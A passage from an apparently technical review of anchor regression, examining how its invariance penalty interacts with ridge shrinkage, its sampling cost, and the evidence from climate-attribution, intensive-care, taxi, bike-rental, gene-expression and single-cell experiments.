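Suppose first that there is no confounding and the anchor does not act directly on the outcome, so that without ridge every γ would give the true coefficients. Take uncorrelated covariates, and for one of them write w for its variance unexplained by the anchor and a for its explained variance. With unlimited data, the combined fit multiplies its true coefficient by

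(w + γa)/(w + γa + λ)

A larger γ weakens the shrinkage on a covariate only if the anchor moves it, because a is zero otherwise. With w = a = 1 and λ = 2, the fit keeps 50% of the coefficient at γ = 1 and 75% at γ = 5. This is equivalent to lowering the ridge penalty on this covariate alone from λ to λ(w + a)/(w + γa).

In a finite sample this can beat ridge even on same-distribution held-out data. Consider eleven covariates, each with variance 2, in a training sample arranged so that they are exactly uncorrelated. The anchor explains half the variance of the first covariate and none of the variance of the others. There are 200 observations, the noise has variance 20, and only one covariate has a nonzero coefficient, which is 1. The table gives the expected error above the noise level, with the best λ for each ridge fit:

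| | Only the anchor-moved covariate matters | Only one of the other covariates matters |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5, no ridge | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Ridge | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Anchor regression with ridge, γ = 5 | 0.44 | 0.77 |

Without ridge, the larger γ only adds variance. With ridge, it lowers the error by 38% if the covariate that the anchor moves is the relevant one. The analyst can then use a larger λ (2.6 instead of 1.1) to suppress the ten irrelevant covariates without shrinking the relevant coefficient as much. If the relevant covariate is among the other ten, the larger γ increases the error because it reduces the shrinkage of an irrelevant covariate's coefficient.

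This gain is unrelated to robustness. An analyst who knew which covariate mattered could give it a smaller ridge penalty directly and reach an error of about 0.10. In comparisons that fix λ and change only γ, such as the solar example of Székely and colleagues, part of any difference in accuracy may therefore come from weaker shrinkage along the anchor's directions.

With confounding, the two penalties can partly replace each other. In the original small system with t = 1.8, the best γ is 3.24 without ridge, 2.15 at λ = 0.3 and 1 at λ = 0.62. In the reversed system, the best γ rises from 3.24 to 4.05 at λ = 0.5, because it must also offset the shrinkage.

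Londschien and colleagues observed the first pattern when they predicted the logarithm of creatinine 24 hours ahead with linear models. Their conventional penalty was an elastic net, which mixes ridge and lasso. When they made it ten times stronger, the best γ fell by a factor of about ten. This suggests that both penalties pulled the important coefficients in the same direction, so conventional regularisation might have provided part of the gain from a larger γ. With boosted trees they saw no clear interaction. They describe anchor regularisation as an additional tool and conventional regularisation as important in both kinds of model.

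### The sampling cost of a larger γ

A larger γ relies more on the variation that comes from the anchor, which is only part of the variation in the covariates. The coefficients therefore become less precise. Londschien calculates the loss exactly for large samples from a system like the small one, except that the confounder has an effect of 1 on the outcome and the anchor is Gaussian:

X ← A + H + ε₁

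Y ← βX + H + ε₂

All four sources of variation have variance 1. The anchor regression coefficient differs from β by d = 1/(2 + γ). For n observations, the variance of its estimate is approximately V/n. For ordinary anchor regression his formula simplifies to

V = (2γ⁴ + 4γ³ + 15γ² + 12γ + 12)/(2 + γ)⁴

V is 0.56 for OLS, 0.63 at γ = 2 and 0.92 at γ = 5, and approaches 2 for the IV solution. Complete invariance therefore needs 3.6 times as many observations as OLS for the same precision.

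Combining this variance with the effect of a shift gives the expected test error. If the test shifts have a mean square τ times that in training, it is approximately

2 − 2d + (τ + 2)d² + (τ + 2)V/n

The first three terms are the error with unlimited data, and the last is the cost of estimation.

| Size of test shifts | Observations | γ = 1 (OLS) | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 20 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 1.91 |
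| τ = 1 | 100 | 1.68 | 1.71 | 1.80 |
| τ = 2 | 20 | 1.89 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| τ = 2 | 100 | 1.80 | 1.78 | 1.83 |
| τ = 5 | 20 | 2.31 | 2.16 | 2.18 |
| τ = 5 | 100 | 2.15 | 1.98 | 1.92 |

At τ = 2, the best choice in the table improves on OLS by about 1%, which would be hard to detect in practice. At τ = 5 and 100 observations, the improvement is 11%. With 20 observations, γ = 2 does slightly better than γ = 5, so the best γ in a small sample can be lower than τ. The approximation is rough at that size because the formula leaves out smaller terms, including the estimator's small-sample bias.

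The anchor in this example is strong, accounting for a third of the variance of X. If its effect on X were 0.3 instead of 1, V would approach 22 for the IV solution, compared with 0.73 for OLS. At τ = 5 and with unlimited data, the best γ would lower the error by only 0.01 instead of 0.25. With a weak anchor, a larger γ therefore raises V sharply and barely reduces the error, unless future shifts are far larger than those in training.

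### Small environments

With equally large environments, sampling noise in the mean residuals caps the effective γ at nₑ, the number of observations in each. Working through the expected squared mean residuals for any γ gives

effective γ = γnₑ/(nₑ + γ − 1)

With ten patients per hospital, a nominal γ of 5 has an effective value of 3.6, and an effective γ of 5 requires a nominal γ of 9. If future shifts have τ = 20, no γ can reach the best trade-off in this dataset. Reaching it requires more patients per hospital, and adding hospitals of the same size does not help.

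Londschien notes that one could subtract an estimate of the noise from each squared mean residual. The sample variance within the environment, divided by nₑ − 1, is an unbiased estimate. But the corrected objective may not be convex, so it may have several local minima or none.

### When the best weight is below 1

A larger γ can also be harmful although the environments clearly differ. Suppose that every hospital adds its own constant to the outcome, perhaps because of how it calibrates its equipment:

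Y = βX + u + ε

The constant u varies between hospitals with variance ω² and is unrelated to X. The noise ε has variance σ². This is a random-intercept model. With unlimited data from an unlimited number of hospitals, every γ gives the coefficient β, so γ affects only the precision of the estimate.

All patients at a hospital share the same u, so the hospital's average contains less information about β than the same number of independent patients would. Generalised least squares, the standard method for correlated errors, gives these averages less weight. For hospitals with nₑ patients each, the weight that minimises the variance of the estimate is

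γ = σ²/(σ² + nₑω²)

This is below 1 whenever the hospitals' constants differ. With σ² = 1, ω² = 0.2 and 20 patients per hospital, it is 0.2. If half the variance of X lies between hospitals and X has variance 2, the variance of the estimated coefficient, multiplied by the total number of patients, is:

| γ = 0 | γ = 0.2 | γ = 1 (OLS) | γ = 5 | γ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 3.50 | 5.00 |

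Going from OLS to γ = 5 more than doubles the variance without adding robustness. The penalty makes the fit use X to explain the differences between hospitals, although the two are related only by chance. This also undermines the earlier argument for setting γ slightly above 1 when there are few hospitals, because chance correlations are largest then.

A larger γ is therefore justified only if the hospitals' mean residuals differ and also vary with their average covariates. This happens in the small system, where the mean residuals rise or fall with the anchor's effect on X. Few datasets have enough hospitals to establish such a pattern. With five hospitals, the correlation between two unrelated normally distributed hospital averages has a standard deviation of 0.5, so even a strong correlation may be due to chance.

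## The climate-model experiments in which anchor regression matched or beat ridge

Climate scientists can simulate far more environments than a hospital study can collect. The claim that an invariance penalty can predict better than ridge comes from their work on attribution, which asks how much of a change in the climate is due to a particular cause, or forcing, such as greenhouse gases. Székely and colleagues treat this as a regression problem. The covariates are one year's temperatures in every cell of a global map, and the outcome is that year's value of the forcing being studied. The fitted coefficients form a map called a fingerprint. If the predictions also respond to a second forcing, a change in the second forcing can lead to a false attribution, so they use it as the anchor. *A direct approach to detection and attribution of climate change* (2019), by the same five authors, had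 already proposed this use of anchor regression, with solar and volcanic forcing as anchors.

### A hotter and a colder sun

The simulations in the solar example all come from one climate model, the Community Earth System Model. The solar constant, the amount of sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, is normal in one baseline simulation, 25 watts per square metre higher in another and 25 lower in a third. Segments of 140 years branch from each baseline, with carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year until it has quadrupled. To make the training data, Székely and colleagues scaled down the average temperature pattern of the solar changes until it corresponded to at most 6 watts per square metre. Because the Earth is round and reflects about 30% of sunlight, changes of 6 and 25 amount to forcings of about 1 and 4.4 watts per square metre.

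| | Ridge (γ = 1) | Ridge and anchor penalties (γ = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Error under a normal sun | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Error under the strong solar changes | 1.32 | 0.62 |
| Correlation of residuals with the solar change | −0.95 | −0.42 |

In the usual trade-off, the penalty raised the error by 27% under a normal sun and cut it by 53% under the strong solar changes. If the squared error grows with the square of the solar change, as in the linear model, the two fits would be equally accurate at a change of about 5 watts per square metre, roughly the size of the training changes. The loss of accuracy under a normal sun was probably this small because a single anchor puts only one constraint on a whole map of coefficients.

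The example also suits the worst-case theorem unusually well. The training changes are scaled-down copies of the test changes, so both move the temperatures in almost the same direction. Carbon dioxide follows the same path whatever the solar output, so the anchor is unrelated to the outcome.

### Twenty-seven climate models

The more realistic experiments use CMIP6, an archive of simulations from modelling centres around the world. Székely and colleagues took 52 historical simulations of the years 1850 to 2014 and 50 control simulations, in which no forcing changes. Each simulation covers 165 years, which gives 16,830 simulated years in total, each with temperatures for 10,368 grid cells. The simulations come from 27 climate models. The researchers counted related variants as one model so that near-copies could not end up in both training and test data.

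In one experiment the outcome is greenhouse-gas forcing and the anchor is the forcing from aerosols, small airborne particles that mostly cool the climate. In the other, the outcome is aerosol forcing and the anchor is CO2 forcing.

Székely and colleagues randomly split the climate models 50 times, using about half for training and half for testing. Within the training half, they chose γ and λ by three-fold cross-validation that left out whole climate models. They tried nine values of γ from 1 to 1,000,000 and 50 values of λ from 1 to 1,000,000,000.

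Choosing the setting with the lowest validation error would have ignored robustness. They therefore looked at both the total error and the anchor-explained error, which is the root mean square of the anchor-explained part of the residuals. Some settings are efficient in the sense that neither error can fall without the other rising. Among these, the range of each error runs from its best value to its worst. The selection rule minimises

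√(½d₁² + ½d₂²)

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances of the two errors from their best values, each divided by its range.

The two errors have equal weights, but how much a given change in either one counts depends on its range. If the total error ran from 0.37 to 0.39 and the anchor-explained error from 0.1 to 0.2, a rise of 0.01 in the total error would count as much as a rise of 0.05 in the anchor-explained error. The rule also counts the anchor-explained error twice, because the total already includes it.

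The table gives the results on the test climate models. Mutual information measures any dependence between the residuals and the anchor, linear or not, and is zero if they are independent.

| Outcome | Anchor | Error | Mutual information | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | Aerosols | 0.38 | 0.19 | 5.0% | 99.3% |
| Greenhouse gases | Aerosols and their square | 0.39 | 0.19 | 5.7% | 99.5% |
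| Aerosols | CO2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 3.8% | 100% |
| Aerosols | CO2 and its square | 0.33 | 0.14 | 6.2% | 97.7% |

With the linear anchors, the predictions explained 72% of the variance of greenhouse-gas forcing and 64% of the variance of aerosol forcing. In the aerosol experiment, the correlation between the residuals and CO2 forcing was only −0.15, but the residuals followed a clear trend once CO2 forcing exceeded about 0.75. Adding the squared anchor, which pushes the residuals towards mean independence, halved the mutual information and raised the error by 10%. It also lowered the usual choice of γ from 1,000,000 to 10. In the greenhouse-gas experiment, the squared anchor did not help.

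The last two columns show the results of an attribution test. For each simulation, Székely and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the predicted and actual forcing over time. They attributed the temperature changes to the forcing if this correlation was more extreme than expected from the control simulations of other test climate models, with an intended false-positive rate of 5%. The false-positive rate is the share of control simulations in which they wrongly detected the forcing, and power is the share of historical simulations in which they correctly detected it.

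The average false-positive rates are close to 5%, but the rates vary widely between climate models. In the greenhouse-gas experiment with the linear anchor, 19 of the 27 climate models had no false positives, while two had rates of about 40%. With the squared CO2 anchor, one climate model had a false-positive rate of about 70%, and another had a power of only about 40%.

These rates do not measure how often a change in aerosols alone would be attributed to greenhouse gases, because aerosols do not change in the control simulations either. Székely and colleagues report the rates only for anchor regression, so the rates do not show whether anchor regression attributes changes more reliably than ridge.

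### Did the penalty lower the error?

For greenhouse gases, Székely and colleagues report that anchor regression had a lower total error than ridge on the validation data at every γ above 1. At the selected settings, however, the two methods had roughly the same total error. The clear improvement was in the anchor-explained error, which fell from about 0.2 to 0.1. In the aerosol experiment, the anchor-explained error also fell significantly, and the total error did not increase. In their conclusion, they claim a lower total error only for "some of the experiments". They describe the results on the test climate models as very similar to those on the validation data.

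These statements are compatible if the selection rule favored a larger gain in robustness over a small reduction in total error. The squares of the two parts of the error add up to the square of the total, so a total of 0.38 for both methods means that the part the anchor does not explain rose from about 0.32 to 0.37. Anchor regression reduced one kind of error and increased the other, leaving the total almost unchanged. This is a weaker result than a lower total error, but still useful.

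The evidence for a lower total error is thin. Székely and colleagues do not state ridge's total error in the text or give an uncertainty for the difference. The 50 splits reuse the same 27 climate models, so the spread across splits would understate the uncertainty. It would be better to compare the two methods' errors on each climate model, although related climate models are not fully independent.

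In the aerosol experiment, all values of γ from 100 upwards gave indistinguishable results near the selected setting, so the eight larger values should not be counted as separate confirmations. This makes sense with a single anchor, because once the fit satisfies the one constraint, raising γ further hardly changes it.

Tuning could also give anchor regression an advantage. Ridge is anchor regression with γ = 1, so the lowest validation error over all values of γ and λ can't be higher than the lowest for ridge. This could explain a lower minimum error for anchor regression, but not a lower error at every γ. Székely and colleagues also used the two-error rule to choose λ for ridge, so the selected ridge fit may not be the most accurate one. This could make the comparison at the selected settings too favourable to anchor regression.

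### Protection or weaker shrinkage

If the lower total error is real, it could come from protection against differences between climate models. Székely and colleagues attribute it to the robustness that the penalty adds, and the validation data did come from climate models not used in the fit. For data like the training data, however, *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) says the penalty is "not used to obtain better statistical finite sample properties".

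Protection should lower the error when the anchor's effects are larger in the new data than in training. Every historical simulation covers the same years and uses the same forcing estimates, so the anchor does not shift. Climate models differ in how strongly their temperatures respond to aerosols, and a stronger response acts like a larger shift, but with random splits the responses should be about as strong in training as in validation on average. That would justify a γ only slightly above 1, yet the reported error was lower even at γ = 1,000,000.

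Weaker shrinkage is a better explanation. In the historical record, greenhouse-gas and aerosol forcing are strongly negatively correlated, because greenhouse-gas warming and aerosol cooling grew together. Ridge pulls predictions towards the average, so it predicts too little greenhouse-gas forcing when that forcing is high. Aerosol forcing also tends to be strong then, so the anchor explains much of this error. The anchor penalty reduces the error by making the predictions respond more strongly.

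A rough calculation supports this. OLS residuals are uncorrelated with the predictions, so their correlation with the outcome is √(1 − R²), where R² is the share of variance explained. An R² of 0.72 gives a correlation of 0.53. If the anchor were perfectly negatively correlated with the outcome, its correlation with the residuals would be −0.53, even if aerosols had no effect on temperature. The correlation reported for ridge is about −0.55. The formula is exact only for OLS on its training data, but the comparison suggests that the penalty mostly corrected predictions that responded too weakly to greenhouse gases.

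Multiplying the predictions of such a fit by about 1.2 would halve the anchor-explained error and raise the total error by about 5%. Anchor regression also halved the anchor-explained error, but with almost no increase in total error. Either anchor regression did more than rescale the predictions, or ridge had shrunk them too far for the new climate models.

Weaker shrinkage would also explain why the penalty raised the error under a normal sun. In the solar example, carbon dioxide is unrelated to the anchor, so the penalty doesn't correct predictions that respond too weakly to carbon dioxide. The comparison isn't decisive, because the solar example also used the same climate model for training and testing and held λ fixed.

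Several tests could separate the two explanations:

| Test | Expected result if the gain comes from protection | Expected result if the gain comes from weaker shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply ridge's predictions by a constant tuned on the validation data | Anchor regression keeps its advantage | Ridge catches up |
| Use greenhouse-gas forcing itself as the anchor | The gain shrinks | The gain remains |
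| Predict unused simulations from the training climate models | The gain disappears | Much of the gain remains |
| Predict simulations in which only aerosols change | Anchor regression does much better than ridge | Anchor regression has little or no advantage |

The last test matters most for attribution because the correlation between the forcings also weakens the worst-case guarantee. With aerosols as the only anchor, the guarantee covers shifts in which greenhouse gases and aerosols change together as they did in training, but not a change in aerosols alone.

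Suppose greenhouse-gas forcing rose by 1 whenever aerosol forcing fell by 1. A fingerprint could respond to only 80% of the greenhouse-gas forcing and make up the other 20% from the aerosols' effect on temperature. Its residuals would be uncorrelated with aerosols throughout the record, so even a very large γ would not correct the fingerprint. But if clean-air rules removed the aerosols while greenhouse gases stayed constant, the predicted greenhouse-gas forcing would fall from 1 to 0.8.

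Székely and colleagues assume that interventions on the anchor leave the outcome unchanged. This is plausible for clean-air rules, but the historical simulations contain little variation of this kind. The researchers mention that existing simulations that change only one forcing could be added to the training data. This would break the correlation there, and some of these simulations could also serve as test data.

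### Detecting warming when natural variability is large

An earlier study avoids the correlation between anchor and outcome. In *Robust detection of forced warming in the presence of potentially large climate variability*, Sippel, Meinshausen and colleagues (2021) asked whether scientists could still detect warming caused by external forcings if the climate's natural swings over decades were larger than most climate models simulate. The study shares four authors with the 2022 study.

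The outcome in this experiment is the forced part of global warming, obtained by averaging at least three simulations from the same climate model, which differ only in natural variability, and smoothing the result. The anchor is the difference between one simulation's global temperature and this average, smoothed over ten years. Because natural swings occur at different times in different simulations, the anchor should be almost unrelated to the outcome. Any advantage of anchor regression over ridge is therefore unlikely to come from the correlation between anchor and outcome that complicates the greenhouse-gas experiment.

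Sippel and colleagues trained on climate models with small natural swings and tested on others with swings about twice as large. The average squared shift was therefore about four times its training value, which is when anchor regression should help. They chose γ and λ with a similar rule, based on total error and the correlation of the residuals with the anchor. One version weighted the two equally, and a more robust version gave the correlation 90% of the weight.

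On climate models with small swings, anchor regression predicted 40-year warming trends about as accurately as three other methods, and more accurately at some settings. The other methods used global mean temperature, the average warming pattern across climate models, and ridge regression. On climate models with large swings, error was 72% to 79% higher for these methods and 35% to 43% higher for anchor regression. If all the methods had had the same error on the models with small swings, anchor regression's error on the models with large swings would have been 17% to 25% lower than the others'.

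Sippel and colleagues also applied the fingerprints to control simulations, which contain no forced warming. Any trend that a method finds there is natural variability that it mistakes for forced warming. The table compares how much the standard deviation of these 40-year trends increased from the climate models with small swings to those with large ones:

| Method | Increase in standard deviation |
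|---|---|
| Global mean temperature | 82% |
| Average warming pattern | 75% |
| Ridge | 75% |
| Anchor regression, equal weights | 43% |
| Anchor regression, more robust version | 28% |

Anchor regression does this by giving negative coefficients to regions with large natural swings, mainly the North Atlantic, the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean. When a natural swing warms the whole globe, the extra warmth in these regions partly cancels the swing's effect on the prediction.

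The choice of λ may have slightly disadvantaged ridge. Sippel and colleagues used the largest λ whose validation error was within 5% of the minimum, although they report that other reasonable values made practically no difference. The test also used only one split of the climate models into two groups, so the differences between methods could partly reflect which climate models were in each group.

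Unlike the 2022 study, this one also applied the fingerprints to real temperature records. For 1980 to 2019, anchor regression with equal weights estimated forced warming at 0.80°C and ridge at 0.79°C, compared with an observed warming of 0.76°C. The penalty hardly changed the estimate, but it reduced the share of the warming that natural variability could explain. Assuming the variability of a typical climate model, at least 85% of the warming was extremely likely to be forced according to anchor regression, compared with 76% when using global mean temperature. With the most variable climate model, the minimum was 56% for anchor regression and about 10% for at least one traditional method.

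Sippel and colleagues caution that their fingerprint protects only against the natural swings represented by the anchor. If all climate models simulated the geographical pattern of these swings incorrectly, anchor regression might be no more robust than the alternatives.

### A later comparison of thirty methods

A larger comparison has since included a version of anchor regression, but no matching version without the penalty. *Forced Component Estimation Statistical Method Intercomparison Project (ForceSMIP)* (Wills, Deser and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 30 methods for estimating forced climate change from a single simulation. Contributors developed their methods on data from five climate models, then submitted estimates for ten datasets without knowing their sources. Five of those datasets came from climate models outside the training data.

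One entry, Anchor-OPLS, applies the anchor penalty to orthonormalised partial least squares, an extension by Durand and colleagues. It predicts the forced change in every grid cell rather than a single global number. It learns spatial patterns from the training climate models, and Wills and colleagues found that methods that do this generally had lower errors than those that do not. But the 30 methods include neither ridge regression nor partial least squares without the anchor penalty, so the comparison cannot isolate the penalty's effect.

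Wills and colleagues also found no systematic difference between results for the five unfamiliar climate models and results for four that contributors had seen in training. Nine simulations are too few to rule out a moderate difference, but the finding suggests that moving to a new climate model is often a mild shift. Protection against that shift is therefore less likely to explain the lower error in the greenhouse-gas experiment.

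## Results from hospitals, taxi trips, cells and standard regression datasets

Outside climate science, the largest test of anchor regression uses intensive-care records. Londschien and colleagues combined nine databases from the United States, Europe and China, covering 400,000 patients and 10 million observations, and used the database label as the anchor. The databases differ in patients, recording software, treatment policies and how often staff measure each value, and any of these can change again at a new hospital.

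The models predict log creatinine 24 hours ahead, log lactate 4 hours ahead, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, and circulatory failure within 8 hours. Each prediction uses 100 to 200 covariates, such as the latest value of a measurement, its recent average and its trend. The researchers always tested on a database not used in training, so they measured the gain in new environments but not the loss of accuracy on new patients at the training hospitals.

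### Anchor boosting

Besides linear models, Londschien and colleagues used a nonlinear version called anchor boosting. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees. Each tree sorts patients into groups, called leaves, and gives every leaf one value. In ordinary boosting, each new tree predicts the residuals that the earlier trees left. In anchor boosting, it predicts

r + (γ − 1)r̄

where r is the patient's current residual and r̄ is the average residual in that patient's database. With γ = 5, a patient with a residual of 1 in a database that averages 0.5 gets a target of 3. The trees therefore favour splits that reduce the average error of whole databases.

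A leaf usually contains patients from several databases, so changing its value changes those databases' average residuals and so the best values for the other leaves. Unlike ordinary boosting, the algorithm therefore solves for all the leaf values in a tree together, then adds a tenth of the result to the model. An earlier version that set each leaf separately broke down whenever γ reached 50, even with very small steps.

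Anchor boosting uses trees, which predict constant values beyond the range of the training data, whereas a linear model keeps extrapolating. Its predictions are therefore less extreme for patients with extreme measurements.

### Gains by database

The table shows roughly how much a γ above 1 can reduce the mean squared error for creatinine, compared with γ = 1. A dash means Londschien and colleagues mention no gain.

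| Test database | Anchor boosting | Linear anchor regression |
|---|---|---|
| eICU (207 US hospitals) | 1% | under 1% |
| MIMIC-III (Boston, 2001–2008) | 1% | under 1% |
| MIMIC-IV (Boston, 2008–2022) | – | – |
| HiRID (Switzerland) | 1% | – |
| SICdb (Salzburg) | – | 1–3% |
| AUMCdb (Amsterdam) | – | – |
| NWICU (Chicago area) | 1% | – |
| Zigong (patients with suspected infections) | – | 1–3% |
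| PICdb (Chinese children's hospital) | 3% | 1–3% |

For kidney injury, the accuracy measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare events. Anchor boosting raised it by about 4% at the children's hospital and by about 1% at some other targets. For lactate and circulatory failure, the penalty helped at some targets, often the three databases held out of training because they were the most different.

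These gains occur at values of γ that suit the target, which an analyst would not know in advance. Cross-validation on the core databases usually chose a γ between 1 and 4. Londschien and colleagues consider this too small for the three most different databases, so the gains on those databases would probably be smaller in practice.

The baseline is the same model at γ = 1, not a separately tuned ridge regression. For the linear models, the researchers repeated the comparison with ridge, lasso and an equal mix of the two, each at three strengths spaced by factors of ten. In these models, the γ penalty and the standard penalties partly replaced each other, so a well-tuned elastic net might already achieve part of the gain.

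### What a gain of 1% is worth

Because noise levels differ so much between databases, Londschien and colleagues also measured accuracy as a number of patients. They trained models on local patients alone, starting with 25, and recorded how many patients it took to match the model trained elsewhere. The penalty roughly doubled this number in the best cases, which were anchor boosting on MIMIC-III and linear anchor regression on eICU, SICdb and Zigong. Error falls slowly as a local dataset grows, so matching even a 1% improvement can take many more patients.

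Londschien and colleagues conclude that the gains are largest for the most dissimilar databases. This holds for the children's hospital when the gain is measured as a percentage of the error. Measured in patients, the gain there is relatively small, because fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the external model. Anchor boosting's largest gain on this scale is on MIMIC-III, whose records come from the same Boston hospital as those of MIMIC-IV, one of the training databases.

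The choice of anchor mattered less than one would expect from the theory. For lactate, the researchers also tried patient identifiers, diagnosis codes, and a combination of database, year, ward, insurance and admission type. With every anchor, some γ above 1 improved the linear model on SICdb, NWICU and PICdb. Staff usually assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, so these codes violate the assumption that nothing else in the system influences the anchor. Being able to use many different anchors is useful in practice, but it makes the reason for the gain less certain. A patient identifier, for instance, captures every lasting difference between patients as well as differences between hospitals.

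### When local data are available

Londschien and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- With very few local patients, it is best to use the external model unchanged.
- With more, it is best to refit the external model to the local data.
- With enough, it is best to ignore the external data and train on local patients alone.

To refit a linear model, they minimise the squared residuals of the local patients plus

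α‖β − β_source‖²

where β_source holds the external coefficients and α sets the strength of the penalty. This is a ridge penalty that shrinks towards the external model instead of towards zero. For boosted trees, they keep the splits and update only the leaf values.

For the core databases other than SICdb, external data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. They stopped helping once data from about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. At the children's hospital, external data were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients for predicting creatinine and lactate. A few hundred local records would therefore probably improve predictions there more than any choice of γ.

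### Taxi trips before and during the pandemic

Londschien tested CVaR anchor regression, which penalises only the worst mean residuals, on a dataset with many more environments. The task is to predict the logarithm of the amount a New York taxi passenger pays, using the trip's distance, duration, time of day, payment type and a few other covariates. The training data are 6.0 million trips from July 2019, and the anchor is the pickup zone, of which there are 261. The test data are 202,790 trips from 235 zones in April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

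He fitted linear models, boosted trees and neural networks, and compared the average error across zones with the error in the worst zones that together account for a tenth of the trips. The penalty covers a share α of the environments, and α = 1 is ordinary anchor regression. For all three types of model, lowering α and γ together reduced the error in the worst zones while the average error stayed about the same. Among models with similar average errors, the improvement extended to about the worst fifth of zones.

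Training the neural network with the penalty requires estimating every zone's mean residual at each step. A random batch of trips would contain very few from quiet zones, so Londschien drew 32 trips from each zone for each batch, or 8,352 in total. He also subtracted an estimate of the sampling noise from each squared mean. He chose between versions of the network by their error in the worst zones on held-out July trips.

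The experiment supports penalising the worst zones rather than all of them, but it is weaker evidence about robustness in general. Londschien presents the errors in graphs and does not state the size of the gain. He evaluates the models only on April trips, so how much accuracy they lose on July trips is unknown. He also includes no ridge baseline, although ridge would hardly change the linear fit with six million trips and a few dozen covariates. The anchor marks differences between zones, but the test shift comes from the pandemic, so the worst-case guarantee would cover the shift only if the pandemic changed trips in the same ways that zones already differed in July.

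### Bike rentals

One of the two data examples in Rothenhäusler and colleagues' original anchor regression paper uses 17,379 hourly counts of bike rentals in Washington from 2011 and 2012. The covariates are temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, and each day is a separate environment. The researchers divided the two years into five consecutive blocks, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The baseline is OLS. With four covariates and this many observations, ridge would give nearly the same fit.

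They judged the models by quantiles of the daily error. The 90% quantile, for example, is the error that the model exceeds on only one day in ten. This measure follows from a second interpretation of the anchor regression objective. Suppose that X, Y and A are jointly Gaussian. The mean residual given the anchor is then Gaussian too, so the expected squared error given the anchor is

W + BZ²

where W and B are the mean squares of the unexplained and the anchor-explained parts of the residual, and Z is a standard normal variable. The q-quantile of this error is W + γB, with γ equal to the q-quantile of Z². Minimising the 90% quantile therefore requires γ = 2.7, while OLS minimises the 68% quantile.

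In the bike data, the best γ for the 90% quantile of the error was about 2, which lowered that quantile by about 10% compared with OLS. For the 5% quantile, the best γ was about 0.35, although the Gaussian formula gives 0.004. Raising γ made the error slightly larger on the days that were easiest to predict, so the trade-off appears within the test data, between easy and hard days. Rothenhäusler and colleagues chose these values of γ using the test blocks, so no other γ could have lowered the 90% quantile by more than that 10% on these data.

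### Gene expression in different tissues

The other example concerns which variables a model selects. Rothenhäusler and colleagues used data from 13 human tissues to predict the activity of one gene from that of more than 12,000 others. They wanted to know whether the strongest associations in one tissue would reappear in another.

The anchors were sex, the genotyping platform, and summaries of genetic and technical variation within each tissue. The tissue label could not be the anchor because the data were already normalised to have a mean of zero in every tissue. The baseline was a lasso fitted after removing the effect of the anchors, with its penalty chosen by cross-validation. Both methods used the same penalty strength.

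The anchor method ranked each gene by the smallest absolute value its coefficient took as γ varied from 0 to 1. A gene ranked highly only if its coefficient stayed large whether or not the model adjusted for the anchors. Across 200 randomly chosen target genes, more of the top 20 associations from this ranking reappeared in other tissues than of the top 20 from the lasso.

More reproducible associations do not necessarily lead to better predictions. On average, the lasso explained 37% of the variance in new samples from the same tissue, but its average R² in other tissues was slightly negative, which is worse than predicting the mean. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report no comparable figure for anchor regression. The main ranking uses no γ above 1, so it does not test the robustness penalty.

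### Single cells

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* tests its penalty on human retinal cells in which biologists disrupted individual genes. The penalty compares second moments, rather than mean residuals, between two environments, and γ = 0 gives OLS. The model predicts the activity of one gene from that of nine others. One training environment contains 11,485 cells with no targeted gene, and the other contains 1,120 cells in which the biologists disrupted one of four predictor genes. The test data come from 417 other interventions.

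| | All training cells | 100 cells per training environment |
|---|---|---|
| γ chosen by cross-validation | 1.93 | 0.28 |
| Test environments where OLS had the lower error | 75.3% | 22.8% |

With all the cells, OLS predicted better in about 314 of the 417 test environments, usually by a small margin, while the penalty gave larger improvements in a few. Part of the paper's explanation is that many test environments were similar to the training data. By its approximate classification, 121 were in the set that even γ = 0 covers. But even if OLS did better in all 121, it must also have done better in about two-thirds of the rest.

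The penalty did much better in the small sample, which is surprising because a smaller sample gives less precise estimates of the differences between environments. All 417 comparisons use the same two fitted models, so another draw of 200 cells could change most of the results at once. The experiment does not repeat the comparisons over many draws, which would show whether the advantage is real. It also has no ridge baseline, which would be especially useful in a sample this small, and does not report errors on new cells from the training environments.

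### A physical system with known causes

The same paper uses a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a known causal graph. The outcome is the infrared light at one sensor, which has five direct causes among 17 covariates. The data include 53 environments with 1,000 observations each, and the researchers trained on each of the 1,378 possible pairs of environments. For 521 pairs, cross-validation chose γ = 0, so the fit was the same as OLS.

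In the other 857 pairs, they tested which covariates had nonzero coefficients:

| | OLS | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Direct causes found, of 5 | 3.23 | 3.19 |
| Other covariates wrongly selected, of 12 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

The penalty therefore removed about one false cause for every two fits. The reported p-value for this difference is about 10⁻¹², but the calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, and each environment appears in 52 of them. The experiment did not measure prediction error in new environments, so it gives no evidence about the trade-off between training fit and robustness.

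### Anchor data augmentation

An earlier method uses anchor regression to create additional training data. Schneider, Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz (2023), in *Anchor Data Augmentation*, sort observations into clusters with similar covariates and use the cluster label as the anchor. They then transform the data as in anchor regression, but with many values of γ on both sides of 1, and divide the result by √γ. An observation X in a cluster with mean X̄ becomes

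X̄ + (X − X̄)/√γ

and the outcome changes in the same way. With γ = 4, each point moves halfway towards the centre of its cluster, and with γ = 1/4, it moves to twice its original distance. The aim is to give neural networks more varied training data without distorting nonlinear relationships too much.

Mixing values of γ largely cancels the robustness penalty. For a linear model, the transformation divides the residual variance within clusters by γ and leaves the squared mean residuals unchanged. Averaging over several values of γ is therefore equivalent to anchor regression with a single value:

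effective γ = 1 / (average of 1/γ)

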